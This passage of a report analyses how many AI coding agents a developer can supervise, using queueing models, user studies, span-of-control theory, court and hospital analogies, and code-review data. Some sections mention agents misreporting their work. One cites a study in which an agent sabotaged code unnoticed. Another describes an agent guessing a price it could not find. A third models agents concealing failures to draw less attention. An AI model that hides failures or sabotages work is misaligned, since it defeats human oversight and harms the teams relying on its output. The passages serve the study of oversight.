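On the invented day, the developer is busy for all six hours with four agents and completes 48 runs. A fifth agent would add no runs and would raise the share of session time when agents aren't working from 60% to 68%. When run lengths vary, a fourth agent still helps by giving the developer something to do while the other three are working, but it adds only about four runs, compared with 14 for the second agent.

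Supervising more than 48 runs in the same six hours requires giving each one less attention. Sixty runs would leave six minutes for each. This is harmless if the time is saved through clearer reports or by finding the right window faster, but if the supervisor reads less of the code, the team increases output by reducing oversight.

Keeping a developer busy all the time is probably too much anyway. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance deteriorated significantly when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the table, when run lengths vary, the developer is busy 67% of the time with two agents and 85% with three, so a team using this threshold would stop at two. The threshold comes from people who control vehicles in real time, and a developer may cope with a fuller schedule because they can let an agent wait.

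The model also treats the number of interruptions as fixed, although agents can be designed to ask more or less often. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as which time zone defines a business day for a sales report. It can search old records for the answer, ask the person, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

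Wang and colleagues show that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask its question early than to put it off. The answer can arrive while the agent works, and the agent can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how much of the supervisor's attention agents use. They also prove that no rule that ranks questions by looking at each task separately is always best, because answering one agent delays the others.

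Their own method compares tasks in pairs to estimate how much they delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, it reduced the total penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The model assumes that every answer is correct and leaves out the review of finished work, which takes up most of the invented developer's attention. Better timing of questions would therefore help that developer less than it helped in the simulations.

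### What a better tool can change

Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction into four steps: choosing which robot to help, recalling its situation, planning what it should do and instructing it. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. They think recalling the situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are.

Long and colleagues designed ParallelPilot to shorten those two steps, based on interviews with 14 developers. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. Thirteen had each run a maximum of between three and eight, and the other had delegated small, separate repairs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several sessions at once and 49% with one.

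In the interviews, developers described five habits that made the work manageable. They planned which tasks could run together, kept agents from editing the same files, logged what each agent had been told, arranged their screens to show every session, and decided which agent to help first. ParallelPilot supports these habits with a planning page that shows which tasks depend on each other, an automatic log with short summaries, and a dashboard where a card blinks when its agent is stuck or has a question.

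The 16 developers who tested the tool on bundles of six tickets were mostly fairly new to running several agents. The trial took place in August 2026 and was within-subjects, meaning that each person worked both with and without the tool. These are the average results:

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Participants who finished all six tickets | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
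| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed them (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and participants ran about one more agent at peak. Long and colleagues found statistically significant differences on every measure they tested in the table except the last two. Participants knew much better when an agent needed them, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more able to correct it. When asked which condition made the results easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it.

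The interviews after the trial suggest why. Some participants said that checking each session by hand had helped them remember what the agents were doing, and that they checked less once the dashboard did it for them. One described "giving up my internal representation", and another noticed that they tended to keep going without inspecting the work deeply. Even so, 14 of the 16 participants preferred the tool.

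The trial is good evidence that a tool can save time spent on coordination, but weaker evidence about how many agents a person should run. The tool's default plan uses three agents, which may partly explain the rise in the peak from 2.31 to 3.25. Some of the gain may also have come from the five-minute introduction to the five habits that participants watched before using the tool. The trial sessions lasted only 20 minutes, so people had little time to forget what an agent was doing, and Long and colleagues say this may understate how hard it is to return to an agent's session.

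Above all, nobody in the trial had to review code, which takes up about five of the 7.5 minutes the invented developer spends on each run. Switching takes only about one minute, and a tool that removed that minute would raise fan-out from 2.6 to 2.8 and the number of runs from 48 to 55, a gain of 15%. To come close to 63%, the tool would also have to shorten the review, and the trial didn't test whether people can review faster without missing flaws.

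### Subtracting the cost of escaped flaws

Fan-out and the queueing model count work that gets done, whether or not it is sound. To find the best number of agents, a team has to subtract the harm from the flaws that its supervisors miss. If the team repairs every flaw it catches before accepting the change, then:

net output = accepted changes − (accepted changes × flaws per change × share of flaws missed × cost of an escaped flaw)

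The loss from an escaped flaw is measured in changes so that it can be subtracted from output. A loss of three changes might mean that the flaw made one change worthless and took as much work to find and fix as two other changes.

The next table applies the formula to the invented developer, with an assumed 0.2 serious flaws per change arriving for review. The catch rates for one and four agents come from the invented planted-flaw test, and the other two are also invented.

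| Agents | Accepted changes a day | Catch rate | Escaped flaws a day | Net output if a flaw costs 3 changes | Net output if a flaw costs 6 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 80% | 0.14 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7 | 75% | 0.35 | 6.0 | **4.9** |
| 4 | 9 | 55% | 0.81 | **6.6** | 4.1 |
| 6 | 10 | 35% | 1.30 | 6.1 | 2.2 |

Four agents are best if each escaped flaw cancels out the value of three accepted changes, and two are best if it cancels out the value of six. A manager who counted only accepted changes would choose six agents in both cases. In the second case, six agents would produce less net value than one.

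The row for six agents exceeds the 48-run limit. If the team still accepts three-quarters of what it receives, 10 accepted changes require about 53 runs, which leaves 6.75 minutes of attention for each run. The lower catch rate reflects that hurry and the strain of following six tasks.

Moving from one agent to two adds 3.5 changes and 0.21 escaped flaws a day. Moving from two to four adds only 2 changes but 0.46 flaws, and moving from four to six adds 1 change and 0.49 flaws. The break-even costs follow from these figures:

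| Cost of an escaped flaw, in changes | Best of the four options |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.0 | 6 agents |
| 2.0 to 4.3 | 4 agents |
| 4.3 to 16.7 | 2 agents |
| More than 16.7 | 1 agent |

The same developer might therefore sensibly run six agents on a prototype and one on a payment system. If one flaw outweighs the value of more than 25 changes, net output is negative even with one agent, and the team needs better checks before it lets agents do that work.

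The best number of agents also depends on how good the agents are. If only 0.1 flaws per change reached review, a flaw that reduced output by six changes would do as much damage overall as one that reduces it by three does now, and four agents would again be best. This assumes that the catch rates stay the same, but people may check less carefully as flaws become rarer.

No experiment has established how fast catch rates fall as agents are added, but a decline is plausible. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites several studies in which oversight got worse when one operator had to monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or in cluttered conditions. It also reports that when people supervise several things at once, the time available to intervene is one of the best predictors of how well they take over, and often matters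 more than experience.

A catch rate of 80% may be too optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed coding tasks with an agent, and some of the tasks contained a defect with no obvious signs. Participants resolved such defects in 28% of the tasks in the first round and 51% in the second. People who often delegated work to AI did no better than the others. Long and colleagues cite a study by Ye and colleagues in which an agent sabotaged the code it wrote for more than 100 developers, and 94% of them failed to detect it. Deliberate sabotage is probably harder to spot than an ordinary mistake, but neither study supports assuming an 80% catch rate without testing the team's own reviewers.

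A team can easily choose the wrong number of agents from a small test. With 40 planted flaws, a measured catch rate of 55% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If the true rate with four agents were 70%, net output would be 7.4, counting each missed flaw as a loss of three changes. If it were 40%, net output would be 5.8, slightly below the 6.0 for two agents. A team with results like these can rule out six agents when flaws are serious, but it would need more data to choose between two and four when flaws are minor.

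### Fatigue and workload

A number of agents that people can supervise comfortably for a day may wear them out over a month. Boston Consulting Group's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies. It linked "AI brain fry", meaning mental fatigue from using or overseeing more AI than one can cope with, to more errors, decision overload and a greater wish to quit.

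Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced brain fry. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. ITPro reports that the share was 18% in software engineering and 26% in marketing.

The Fortune article *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the result that has attracted the most attention. Workers reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools, and much lower productivity when they used four or more. Workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of those without it.

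The survey counted tools, not agents, so its result doesn't establish a limit of three agents. A developer can run six agents in one tool, or use four tools in a week without ever having two open at once.

Even if this survey had counted agents, it couldn't have shown how many one person can supervise. The cross-sectional survey questioned each person once, in January 2026 according to Search Engine Journal, so it compares people who use four tools with people who use three. The two groups probably differ in many other ways. Those with four tools may have more demanding jobs, or may have added tools because they were already falling behind. In either case, taking a tool away wouldn't make them more productive. The survey also asked people to judge their own productivity, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged theirs.

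A group average can also hide differences in personal limits. If half the workers did best with two tools and half with six, the average might peak at a number in between that suited nobody. To find one person's limit, a team has to vary how many agents that person supervises and measure what changes. The survey is still a good reason to include fatigue in those measurements.

The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a short questionnaire developed at NASA in the 1980s. Straight after a task, people rate six aspects of it from 0 to 100. The simplest version averages the six ratings. In the original version, people also compare the aspects in pairs and choose which one in each pair contributed more to their workload. Six aspects make 15 pairs, and the number of times someone chooses an aspect becomes its weight:

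weighted workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

The invented developer's ratings might look like this:

| Aspect | What the person rates | Weight | Two agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and remembering the task took | 4 | 55 | 75 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace was | 5 | 40 | 80 |
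| Performance | How well it went, from perfect (0) to failure (100) | 3 | 25 | 45 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 2 | 50 | 70 |
| Frustration | How irritated or stressed the person felt | 1 | 20 | 45 |
| Simple average | | | 33 | 53 |
| Weighted workload | | | 41 | 68 |

The separate ratings are often more useful than the total. Here, temporal demand rose most, so the developer would probably benefit from letting agents wait longer for an answer. If mental demand had risen most, giving the developer tasks that are more closely related might have helped more.

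NASA-TLX has no score above which work becomes unsafe, and people use the scale differently, so it is best for comparing the same person under different conditions. The ratings also can't replace a catch rate, because someone who has stopped checking the agents' work may report a very light workload.

The people doing the work are a better source of workload ratings than an AI model's predictions, though using predictions would save time. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) had AI agents simulate people doing various tasks and give NASA-TLX scores. The agents detected most of the changes that made a task harder, but they missed some in the email and website tasks, so they may have underestimated the workload.

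A team that already limits developers to one, two or four agents in randomly chosen weeks can add the questionnaire at the end of each day and compare workload with net output. In the invented example, if each escaped flaw counts as a loss of three changes, moving from two agents to four adds only 0.6 changes a day and raises the weighted workload from 41 to 68. With those results, many teams would reasonably choose two agents.

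## What studies of managers, clinicians and other parallel workers add

Researchers have modelled or measured what happens as managers, judges and doctors divide their attention among more pieces of work. Although none of these workers was supervising AI agents, some of the results apply to a developer with four agent sessions open. Others depend on conditions that agents don't meet.

### Counting relationships

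The number of subordinates one supervisor directs is called the span of control. The classic argument for keeping it small comes from Graicunas (1937), in *Relationship in Organization*, an essay first published in 1933. It imagines Tom, who supervises Dick and Harry. Tom can speak to each man alone, which makes two relationships. He can also speak to Dick with Harry present or to Harry with Dick present, and each behaves differently in company, which makes two more. Finally, he has to bear in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick. Two subordinates therefore give Tom six relationships to manage. For n subordinates the total is:

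relationships = n × (2^(n−1) + n − 1)

| Subordinates | Direct | Between subordinates | In groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |

A fifth subordinate more than doubles the total number of relationships a supervisor must deal with, from 44 to 100. Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates and most probably only four.

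Graicunas's formula is exact, but he assumes the limit of four subordinates rather than deriving it. He supposes that one supervisor can watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 in groups, which are the formula's figures for four subordinates. The count also gives equal weight to a daily conflict between two departments and a meeting that never takes place.

Graicunas recognized that the count is misleading when subordinates have little to do with each other. He excluded routine work, in which each person has a separate task. He also cited a British general in the First World War who had six direct subordinates, one more than the rule allows. Three of them commanded infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another.

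Agents in separate sessions are usually like those brigades. If one fixes a bug in the payment code while another writes documentation, neither affects the other. A developer supervising four such agents has four relationships to manage instead of 44.

The extra relationships return when agents edit the same code. One agent may rename a function that another is still using, and each change can pass its own tests and fail when somebody combines them. The number of pairs is a better guide to this problem than Graicunas's total, because most conflicts involve two changes at a time:

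possible pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Four agents make 6 pairs and six agents make 15. Suppose the invented developer had to spend 10 minutes a day reconciling the work of each pair. With four agents, that would take one of the six hours and leave time for 40 runs instead of 48. With six agents, it would take two and a half hours and leave time for only 28.

Usually only a few pairs of tasks overlap. The six tickets in the trial by Long and colleagues made 15 possible pairs, but only two were linked. A team can count overlaps from its records by listing the pairs of sessions that changed the same file on the same day. If that number rises faster than the number of agents, dividing the work differently will probably help more than a better dashboard.

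### Handling only the exceptions

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model in which the limit is the manager's time. Workers deal with the problems they can solve and pass the rest up to someone more knowledgeable. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version with two layers. Each worker spends one unit of time on a problem, and each request for help takes h units of the manager's time. A manager who is fully occupied can then support:

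span of control = 1 ÷ (h × share of problems the workers can't solve)

If a task takes a worker an hour and answering a question takes the manager 15 minutes, h is 0.25. If workers get stuck on 40% of tasks, each uses six minutes of the manager's time per hour, so the manager can support 10 workers. Better workers who got stuck on only 20% of tasks would raise the span to 20.

The formula is closely related to fan-out. On the invented day, every 12-minute run ends with 7.5 minutes of the developer's attention. The share of work that reaches the developer is therefore 100%, and h is 7.5 ÷ 12, or 0.625. The span is 1.6, the same as the average number of agents working. If only 40% of the runs needed the developer, the span would be 4, and the developer would keep two and a half times as many agents working without spending more time on them.

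This gain depends on the assumption that workers in the model know when they have failed and ask the manager about every failure they can't fix. The manager therefore never has to look for mistakes in work that a worker believes is finished.

People don't always meet this condition, and agents certainly don't. In one of the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent that couldn't find the price of a child's aquarium pass guessed it. The next table shows how such guessing affects the span. It uses the same hour-long tasks, 15-minute questions and 40% of tasks that agents can't do, plus the assumption that a mistake the manager finds also takes 15 minutes to correct.

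| What agents and manager do | Manager's minutes per task | Agents per manager | Tasks accepted with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents ask whenever they fail | 6 | 10 | 0% |
| Agents ask about half their failures, manager accepts the rest unread | 3 | 20 | 20% |
| Agents ask about half, manager checks the rest for 6 minutes each | 10.8 | 5.6 | 0% |
| Agents ask about half, manager checks the rest for 15 minutes each | 18 | 3.3 | 0% |

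The second row looks best in any record of time spent, because agents that hide their failures need less attention. A manager who sees fewer questions may conclude that the agents have improved and assign more agents to each developer, even though a fifth of the accepted work is wrong.

The last two rows are also too favourable because they assume that checking catches every mistake. At the 55% catch rate from the invented planted-flaw test, 9% of tasks would still contain a mistake after checking.

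Before using Garicano's formula, a team therefore needs to know how often its agents speak up:

asking rate = failures the agent raised ÷ all failures

The asking rate is the share of all genuine failures that agents raise through questions and error reports. To estimate the total, somebody has to examine a random sample of the runs that agents reported as complete and estimate how many failures went unmentioned. Suppose agents raise 30 genuine failures in a week and report another 300 runs as complete. If the reviewer finds failures in 5 of 50 sampled runs, there were probably about 30 unreported ones, and the asking rate is about 50%. A sample that small gives only a rough figure, but it is enough to rule out reading only what agents ask about.

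### Hierarchies that include AI agents

Ide and Talamàs extend the model to an economy in which firms can employ AI agents alongside people. Each person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve, from 0 to 1. All the agents have the same level of knowledge. A firm can use them as workers, who take on tasks, or as "solvers", who answer workers' questions. Computing power is plentiful, so human time is the scarce resource.

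In their numerical examples, answering a question takes half as long as doing a task. Under the formula, one person can support 3.5 agents that solve 42.5% of problems by themselves, or 13 agents that solve 85%. The second kind of agent solves twice as many problems, but one person can support almost four times as many of them, because that number depends on how often agents fail. A small improvement in a very reliable agent can therefore change a supervisor's job more than a large improvement in an unreliable one.

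The model also predicts who will supervise. If agents know about as much as the former workers, the most knowledgeable people supervise agents, and some former workers become solvers. The remaining human workers have less knowledgeable supervisors than before. If agents know as much as the former solvers, the agents answer questions from the least knowledgeable workers, and some former solvers return to ordinary tasks.

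Introducing AI agents can increase or reduce a supervisor's span. With the less capable kind of agent, the span grows for supervisors whose previous staff knew less than the agents and shrinks for those whose staff knew more. A senior engineer who used to direct experienced colleagues might get questions more often from agents than from those colleagues.

Total output is higher when agents can carry out tasks alone than when they can only give advice. Agents that work alone benefit the most knowledgeable people most, but the least knowledgeable are better off with agents that only advise.

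These results rely on the strong assumptions that everyone can observe how much a worker knows and that an agent is a perfect substitute for a person who knows the same amount. In the model, an agent therefore recognises its limits as reliably as that person would. Firms also never have one agent supervise another, since both would fail on exactly the same problems. In practice a second agent often finds the first one's mistakes, so the model probably underestimates what automated review can do.

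Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, drop the assumption that failures are visible. In their model some of the AI's answers are wrong but look right, and only a person who knows the subject can tell the difference. The firm therefore has workers check everything the AI does. When AI takes over the easier tasks, the workers' time per task becomes:

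worker time = (1 − r) + r × (v + e × c)

Here r is the share of tasks the AI does and e is its error rate. Checking a task takes v and redoing a faulty one takes c, both as fractions of the time a worker would need to do the task by hand. In one of the paper's illustrations, v is 0.4 and c is 0.8. With an assumed error rate of 20%, an AI that does half the tasks saves 22% of workers' time. Checking and repairing the AI's work takes another 28%.

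The next table uses the same illustration to calculate the span of control, which in this model means the number of human workers per human expert. The span therefore doesn't show how many agents one person can supervise.

| Share of tasks the AI does | Worker time per task | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 6.5 |

The ratio falls slightly before it rises. At first, AI reduces the hours a firm needs from its workers by more than it reduces the difficult problems that reach the experts. Later, as AI handles harder tasks, the firm has to hire workers who know enough to check its work, and such workers seldom need an expert. Xu and colleagues find the same dip in all four of the ways of using AI that they study, and they warn firms against cutting senior staff too early. The dip in this example is too small to give that warning much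 support. When AI does half the work, the firm needs about a fifth fewer workers and about a fifth fewer experts.

Their most useful point for someone supervising agents is that checking takes knowledge as well as time. A developer who can't tell whether an agent's database code is right gains nothing from another hour to look at it. However, experienced people in the oversight experiments still accepted a large share of flawed work when they had time to look, so the model's assumption that workers who know enough find every error is too strong.

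### Judges with too many open cases

A developer who moves between agent sessions works much like a judge who hears one case for 20 minutes and then turns to another. Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2014), in *Time Allocation and Task Juggling*, model a worker who keeps receiving new projects, and show that working on too many at once lowers the rate of output and makes each project take longer. They suggest that people do it anyway because each client or colleague presses for their own project to come first. A dashboard that flags every waiting agent could put similar pressure on a developer.

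Part of the delay is arithmetic. Suppose a judge has two cases that need two hearings each. If the judge finishes one before starting the other, the cases end after two and four hearings, an average of three. If the judge alternates between them, they end after three and four, an average of 3.5. The judge holds four hearings either way, but alternating makes the first litigant wait longer without finishing the second case any sooner.

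The gap widens with more tasks. On the invented day, 48 runs produced 12 changes, an average of four runs per change. Suppose the developer has four changes in progress, each needing four spells of attention, and an agent is always ready when the developer turns to it. The 16 spells take two hours in total, whatever their order. The average change is ready after 75 minutes if the developer finishes each one before turning to the next, but after 109 minutes if the developer rotates among them.

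The economists tested the idea in Milan's labour court, where a lottery assigns cases and judges must hold the first hearing within 60 days. As a result, some judges open more cases at once than others by chance. According to the summary in *Multitasking, Multi-Armed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary* (Bray, Coviello and colleagues, 2016), 1% more multitasking made cases last 2% longer. Some Italian judges dismissed the result, saying they couldn't work on fewer cases at once.

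Bray and colleagues ran a field experiment in Rome's labour court of appeals. Judges there had always booked one hearing at a time. When a case needed another, it went to the back of the calendar and came up again about nine months later, after the judge had seen more than 500 other cases. From January 2011, six judges estimated how many hearings a new case would need and booked them all at the start, about six weeks apart. The other 44 judges carried on as before.

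Over the next three years, the six judges completed 11% more cases a day than the comparison group, although the two groups had worked at the same rate before. Their cases took 111 days less, or 12%. Parties also appealed their decisions 3.8% less often, so the extra speed doesn't seem to have come from careless rulings.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of busy and less busy judges, because the researchers changed how the judges worked and measured what followed. But it comes from only six judges, all in the same section of the court, who had agreed to the change after hearing the argument for it. Unwilling judges might have gained less.

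Under the new schedule, the judges still worked on several cases at once. Lawyers need about six weeks to prepare between hearings, so the judges kept enough cases open to fill that time. A developer can follow the same principle by opening enough sessions to stay busy during runs and, when two agents are waiting, turning first to the one whose change is closest to finished.

But Bray and colleagues show that finishing old cases first is best when a case becomes more likely to end with each hearing. In Rome, 29% of first hearings ended the case, compared with 37% of second, 45% of third and 50% of fourth hearings. If the chance had fallen with each hearing, because the cases that dragged on were mostly hard ones, the judges would have done better to hear newer cases first.

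Agents' work could fit either pattern. Some changes move steadily towards completion, while others make no progress over repeated runs because the agent has misunderstood the problem. A team can find out which is more common by calculating what share of first runs complete a change, then what share of second runs do, and so on. If the share starts falling after, say, the fifth run, the developer should stop prioritising sessions that have passed that point and consider restarting them with better instructions.

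The experiment also gives a reason to return to sessions soon. For six of the eight types of case in the Roman court, judges were less likely to finish a case the longer it had been since the previous hearing. Bray and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. An 18-minute wait is much shorter than nine months, but developers can also forget what they told an agent, and they are likely to forget more when they leave a session overnight.

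### Emergency physicians

Emergency physicians look after several patients at once because much of the treatment happens without them. While one patient waits for a blood test, the doctor can examine another. *Does Multitasking Improve Performance?* (KC, 2014) studied how the number of patients affected physicians' speed and quality of care in a busy emergency department.

As physicians took on more patients at once, the total time needed to discharge a given number of patients fell at first, then rose beyond a certain point. Moderate multitasking was associated with better care, but at high levels physicians detected fewer diagnoses and more patients came back within 24 hours.

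Physicians in one study got through patients fastest when handling about five at once, but return visits were least common at about four, according to 1cademy's reading notes on the study, *Hypothesis 2 Results*. Adding a fifth patient therefore made physicians a little faster but somewhat reduced quality. The study covered 19,562 stretches of work, averaging five hours and 7.5 patients each, according to 1cademy's *Busy Period*. The best number probably differs between physicians.

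The figures of four and five shouldn't be used as limits for agents, because they depend on how long blood tests take and how much of a physician's time each patient needs, just as fan-out depends on the lengths of runs and reviews. The order in which quality and speed start to decline is more useful. If quality declines first, a manager who adds agents until output stops rising will go past the best number, as in the invented comparison that deducted for escaped flaws.

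The improvement at low levels could also occur with agents, because a developer with only one agent may get bored while waiting and check its work less carefully than a developer with two. The invented planted-flaw results left out this possibility, since their catch rate falls with every added agent. A test that compares only one agent with four would miss the effect, so it should include at least one number in between.

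The study observed physicians in their normal work rather than assigning patients to them at random. Physicians tend to have more patients when the department is crowded, and crowding can harm care in other ways, for example by delaying tests. This makes the exact turning points less certain than the general shape.

Other studies that Bray and colleagues review reach different conclusions about whether multitasking helps, mainly because they consider different drawbacks and benefits. One estimated that a Chicago hospital could treat 20% more patients if its physicians lost no time resuming work with each patient. This is close to the 15% more runs the invented developer could complete if switching between sessions took no time. In another hospital, going from a fairly low to a fairly high number of patients increased delays by 26%. But researchers also found that waiters were more focused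 when they had more tables and that bankers were more productive when their work varied from day to day. Several of the studies recommend moderate multitasking, enough to fill time otherwise spent waiting.

### Which results apply to agents

Four conditions largely determine whether a result from another job applies to agents: whether tasks affect one another, whether interruptions can wait, whether errors become apparent quickly, and whether the people or machines doing the work ask for help when they need it. The table compares supervising coding agents with four other jobs, including two often suggested as parallels: answering several customers in live chat, and covering several operations at once as an anaesthesiologist with a trained colleague in each room.

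| Job | Do tasks affect each other? | How urgent are interruptions? | Do errors show? | Does someone ask for help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Rarely | They can wait for weeks | Sometimes, on appeal | Hearings are scheduled, so it matters little |
| Emergency physician | Sometimes, through shared staff and beds | Often very urgent | Often within hours or days | Usually, through nurses, monitors or the patient |
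| Live-chat worker | Rarely | A customer is waiting for a reply | Often, when the customer says the advice didn't work | Yes, the customer does |
| Anaesthesiologist | Rarely | Sometimes a matter of seconds | Usually at once, on the monitors | Usually, because a trained colleague is watching |
| Developer with agents | Only if they edit related code | They can usually wait | Often not for weeks | Not reliably |

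The findings about judges apply best because they concern the order in which one person attends to independent tasks that can wait, and a developer with separate agent sessions is in the same position. Their reassurance about quality doesn't apply, since a losing party has a strong incentive to look for mistakes in a judgment, whereas an agent's code may go unchecked.

Supervising agents seems closer to live chat than to courtroom work, because it also involves several typed conversations at once. But customers complain about bad answers, so a chat worker who takes on too many will soon see it in the customers' replies. Agents carry on with whatever instructions they receive, and a developer who handles too many may see nothing unusual until users report the bugs.

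Overlapping urgent needs limit the number of operations an anaesthesiologist can supervise more than the average workload does. Suppose each operation urgently needs the anaesthesiologist 10% of the time, independently of the others. Two operations will both need help 1% of the time, but with four, at least two will need it at once about 5% of the time, even though emergencies occupy the anaesthesiologist for less than half the day. A hospital therefore can't choose how many operations to assign by filling the anaesthesiologist's time, the method used in fan-out.

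Most coding agents can wait for the developer's attention, but one that is changing a live database or emailing customers is more like a patient under anaesthesia, because a mistake may be impossible to undo by the time the developer looks. The number of such agents running at once should depend on how quickly the developer can step in when two go wrong at the same time. That may mean running only one, while several ordinary sessions wait.

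## Adding up costs and output for the team, the firm and the economy

On the invented day, the developer worked eight hours and produced 18 standard hours of output, a labour productivity of 2.25. A standard hour is what the same developer would produce in an hour without agents, and work that nobody would otherwise have done counts at half value. The productivity figure leaves out the time colleagues spent reviewing the changes and the cost of running the agents, so an employer who uses it to plan a whole team will expect too much.

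### Charging colleagues' time to the work that caused it

When agents help one developer submit more changes, colleagues have to review them, repair the ones that fail, or wait while the queue clears. To include this, the team adds their hours to the author's:

team labour productivity = lasting output ÷ (author's hours + colleagues' extra review and repair hours)

If colleagues spend two extra hours reviewing the invented developer's changes, labour productivity falls to 18 ÷ 10, or 1.8. Only the review time added by using agents counts, because handwritten code needs review too.

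Waiting is harder to count. A colleague whose work depends on an unreviewed change usually does something else in the meantime, so a delay of several days may waste few working hours. The team should count only the hours the colleague lost, for example in redoing work after the shared program had changed, and report the delay separately.

Suppose everyone on the team works like the invented developer and reviews as much as others review for them. Every six hours with agents create two hours of review, so each person must split those six hours into 4.5 with their own agents and 1.5 reviewing colleagues' changes. Each then produces 14 standard hours a day, a labour productivity of 1.75. A manager who multiplied one developer's 18 hours by the size of the team would overestimate its output by 29%.

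A team's measured productivity rises when people skip reviewing changes, whether their own or their colleagues', so the team also has to report what share of its changes a person reviewed.

### What happened to review in practice

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm where that share fell sharply. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers until April 2026. The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

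Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and attribute a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's use of AI. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, so AI or something else could have caused it. The gain was large in newer parts of the code but small and statistically uncertain in older ones.

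| At the company | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in total | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

These shares imply that the number of pull requests with a commented human review grew only about 1.7-fold. Maintaining the old standard would have taken almost twice as many such reviews as people wrote. Much of what was given up for the extra output was therefore scrutiny, which timesheets would not record. Reverts did not become more common, which is somewhat reassuring, but people revert only the changes whose flaws they notice.

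Reviewers' own accounts are consistent with this. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who could compare, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Nearly half said they more often met authors who couldn't explain their own changes. The median respondent reviewed for 6 to 10 hours a week, or at most two hours a day. That includes review that handwritten code would have needed anyway, so the example's two extra hours a day is a high estimate.

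Reviewers who used AI did not report less trouble keeping up than those who didn't, although most of them thought it made their reviews better and faster. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. The survey measures perceptions, only 9% of those invited responded, and three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells coding assistants.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that GitHub's AI reviewer eased the burden on maintainers of open-source projects, but that more pull requests failed. Contributors submitted more pull requests at first, but later submitted fewer than the comparison group.

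### Delivery data from DORA and Faros

Two widely quoted sources cover many more firms. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from a research programme at Google, draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. It links AI use to faster software delivery but also to more releases that fail or need urgent repair. DORA, as quoted by RedMonk (2025), interprets its estimates to mean that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses more AI will report being more effective and having less stable releases. This is a correlation between survey answers, and Google sells AI coding tools.

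Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses records from the software systems of 22,000 developers. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when AI use was lowest with the two when it was highest. Completed tasks per developer rose by 34%, the median time in review by 442%, and pull requests merged without any review by 31%. Faros sells software for tracking what AI coding costs and produces, so it benefits from alarming figures.

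The report's most alarming figure is a 243% rise in incidents per pull request, but monthly incidents rose by only 58%. For a single team, both could be true only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half, yet Faros also reports 16% more merged pull requests per developer. The averages probably cover different teams or depend heavily on a few extreme ones. The report gives no starting level for the rise in unreviewed merges, so it could mean an increase from 3% to 4% of pull requests or from 30% to 39%. It also has no comparison group, so the figures include the effects of whatever else changed over the two years.

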